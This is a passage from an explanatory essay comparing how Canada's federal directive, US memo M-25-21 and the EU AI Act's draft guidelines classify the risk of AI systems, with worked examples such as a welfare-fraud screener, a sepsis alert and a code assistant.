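Canada's directive, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, applies when a federal department uses software to make or help an official make an administrative decision, such as whether to grant a visa or benefits. The department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The risk questions include how long a decision's effects last, whether anyone can reverse them, and how vulnerable the affected people are. Each answer earns points, and the total as a percentage of the maximum determines the impact level.

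| Level | Score | Typical effects | Peer review before launch | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Slight, brief and reversible | None | The software can decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one outside expert, or a published technical description | The software can decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | Serious, lasting and hard to reverse | As for level II | A person makes the final decision |
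| IV | 76–100% | Very serious and irreversible | At least two outside experts, or a published technical description | A person makes the final decision |

At every level, the department has to test its data for bias before launch, monitor the results afterwards and publish its questionnaire. A level III system also needs approval from the head of the department, and a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board.

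The scale is closer than the EU's list to what stakes mean in practice, because it asks about severity, duration and reversibility directly. But safeguards can lower the level. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, the questionnaire takes 15% off its risk score. Suppose a benefits system scores 58%, which is level III. With the deduction its score becomes

$$58\% \times 0.85 = 49.3\%$$

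which is level II, and the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. The points reward a department for having procedures, whether or not it has shown that they work. It would be safer to set the level from the risk score alone and use good safeguards to meet the requirements, not to avoid them.

### High-impact AI in US agencies

Under memo M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, a federal agency's use of AI is "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. This includes effects on civil liberties, health, and access to housing, credit, work or government services. The definition also covers critical infrastructure and sensitive government assets. The memo lists purposes that agencies should presume to be high-impact, though an agency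 can decide in writing that a particular system does not meet the definition.

For each high-impact use, the agency has to test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results, and write an impact assessment that includes the expected benefits. After launch, it must monitor the system for harm and declining performance. It also has to train the staff who use the system, make sure people can intervene, offer a way to appeal, and seek comments from users and the public. If the agency cannot see inside a commercial product, it can test the product by sending queries and checking the answers.

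Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, and were supposed to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical work, but must report the waiver to the budget office and review it every year. Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the full requirements if the agency tracks them and, where possible, lets people choose whether to take part. This exemption makes sense for a trial of a new form-filling assistant, but would be risky for a system that could do irreversible harm to its first users.

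Little public information exists about compliance. Agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but these mostly show whether an agency says it has completed a step, not how well the system performed. Under a similar memo from 2024, agencies got extra time for more than 200 uses that affected rights or safety, so missed deadlines were common even before the current rules.

### Three products under three sets of rules

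The table classifies three familiar kinds of product, assuming that the high-risk duties in the EU are in force.

| Product | European Union | Canada's federal directive | US federal memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare-fraud screener | High-risk | Probably level II or III | High-impact if its flags are a principal basis for decisions |
| Sepsis alert | High-risk | Does not apply | High-impact in a federal hospital, but does not apply in others |
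| Code assistant | Normally not high-risk | Does not apply | Normally not high-impact |

**Welfare-fraud screener.** The European Commission's draft includes almost exactly this example. Software that flags applications for investigation is high-risk even if an official then decides whether there was fraud, because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or suspension of payments. A city that built such a model would have to set performance thresholds in advance, check the training data for bias, give staff the power to override the model and assess its effect on people's rights. Amsterdam did much of this voluntarily, but it never set a limit on bias that its model could meet. The Act would have required thresholds but not a particular measure of fairness, so when measures disagree, as four did in Amsterdam, a provider could choose the one on which its model does best.

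In Canada, an outside expert would normally review the screener before launch. An official would have to make the final decision at level III but not at level II. A US agency would need to test the screener's likely results and offer appeals, but it might argue that the investigator's findings, rather than the flag, were the principal basis for the decision. The EU draft leaves much less room for that argument. Neither North American rule would have covered Amsterdam's project, because neither applies to a city's own screener.

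In the EU, a sepsis alert would probably be high-risk from August 2028, because software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients usually counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A program that only ranked patients in an emergency department and did not count as a device would be high-risk from December 2027 as a listed use. In the United States, a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs would have to test an alert before using it, because the memo's list includes assessing patients' risks. A silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham would be a natural way to do so. The memo doesn't require private hospitals to test the alert, and the device rules determine whether it needs approval. Canada's directive doesn't apply because a clinical warning isn't an administrative decision, and most hospitals are not federal anyway.

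The European Union, Canada and the United States normally require no tests for a code assistant, which is sensible for a tool that completes lines of code. An agent with permission to delete a company's live database is much more dangerous, but they usually require no tests for it either, because the EU's list of high-risk uses does not cover lost business data. The agent could become high-risk if it controlled safety equipment on a power grid, or if an employer used its records to rate programmers' performance, because monitoring workers is a listed use.

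### Where the classes miss the stakes

The risk class also fits the stakes poorly in other cases in the draft guidelines. Software that analyzes an emergency call for signs of a life-threatening condition is high-risk, but software that transcribes a poor-quality call and picks out keywords is not, because it doesn't assess how urgent the call is. Yet if it writes "breathing" when the caller said "not breathing", the person answering may send help too late.

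The law can also class a system as high-risk when its errors seem minor. Hans de Zwart's alternative for Amsterdam was to search for people who miss out on welfare. Such a system would apparently be high-risk if it evaluated whether each person was eligible, because the European Commission puts software that checks people's eligibility for preventive health screening in that class, even when it only sends out invitations. The case for testing such systems is stronger than it first looks because, although a needless invitation does little harm, people the system overlooks may go without money or care and would never know that it had considered them.

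The classes also don't depend on the measured error rate. If one screener wrongly flags 100 of 10,000 honest applicants and another wrongly flags 2,000 of 10,000, the same duties apply to both. The EU class doesn't depend on how many people are exposed either, so the same basic rules apply to a screener for a small town and one for a whole country.

Leaving error rates out makes sense because the class decides how much testing a system needs, so it can't depend on the results of those tests. If a low error rate could put a system in a lower class, providers would have an incentive to test on easy cases. Error rates should instead determine whether a system passes. The Act requires providers to set thresholds for this, but doesn't specify how the thresholds should reflect the harm errors could cause.

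### When one assistant has many uses

A general assistant is hard to classify because its stakes can change with each question. The draft guidelines exempt a chatbot that tells a welfare official an applicant's age, provided the official reviews the information, but they treat a chatbot that answers legal questions about whether that applicant qualifies as high-risk. An official could easily ask the same assistant both questions.

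The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies general-purpose assistants by how their providers present them. If a provider markets an assistant for almost any purpose and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the assistant counts as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. Under a strict reading, many popular assistants would be high-risk. Their providers would then have to test them for recruitment, credit, benefits and many other uses, or clearly exclude those uses wherever they describe the product.

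When a provider rules out a use, a customer may still adapt the product for it, but the legal duties then move to the customer. For example, a city that adapts an assistant to make decisions on benefits, which its provider had ruled out, becomes the provider in law and has to do the testing. Under the European Union's July amendments, the original company does not have to hand over its documentation if it has clearly said that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. This is fair to a company whose warnings a customer ignored, but the city would have to prove that the assistant was safe with little of the evidence the company holds. A city in that position should probably not use the assistant.

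It is even harder to catch an official who types a question into a chatbot that the city hasn't adapted. OpenAI moves sensitive conversations to a safer model, and a similar approach could partly help here. An assistant could detect questions about a person's eligibility and refuse them, or send them to a version tested for that purpose. The detector would miss some, so the city would still need to tell its staff which questions they may ask.

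### Who decides the class, and do they agree?

In all three systems, the organisation that wants to use or sell the AI usually makes the first classification. It knows the product best, but it also saves money if the class is low. In the EU, a provider that exempts itself has to write down its reasons before release and register the system in a public database. The July amendments removed the summary of why the provider thinks the exemption applies from the database entry. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but journalists and applicants will have less information when they suspect a mistake.

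Fixed classes make such mistakes easier to correct. An inspector can read a program's manual to confirm that it flags benefit claims, whereas checking that it makes fewer than one serious error in 10,000 cases could take months. Companies can also plan their testing years ahead, and a use has the same class in every EU country. A purely case-by-case system might match the stakes better in theory, but it would give the organisation with the best lawyers and statisticians an advantage in every dispute.

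These benefits depend on different people putting the same system in the same class. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the German initiative appliedAI assessed 106 business uses of AI under drafts of the law. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not clearly classify the other 40%, so the true high-risk share of the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The final Act and the European Commission's examples have presumably settled some of the unclear cases, but the examples are not binding, and the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page listed them as a draft open for comment until 23 July 2026.

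The appliedAI study shows how often one group was unsure, not how often separate groups would disagree. To measure disagreement, researchers could give the same product descriptions to several companies, lawyers and inspectors working independently. It would be most useful to count how often they agreed on the systems that at least one of them labelled high-risk, because overall agreement can be high by chance. Two people who each labelled a random 20% of systems high-risk would still agree on 68% of all systems, mostly because both had labelled the same ones low-risk.
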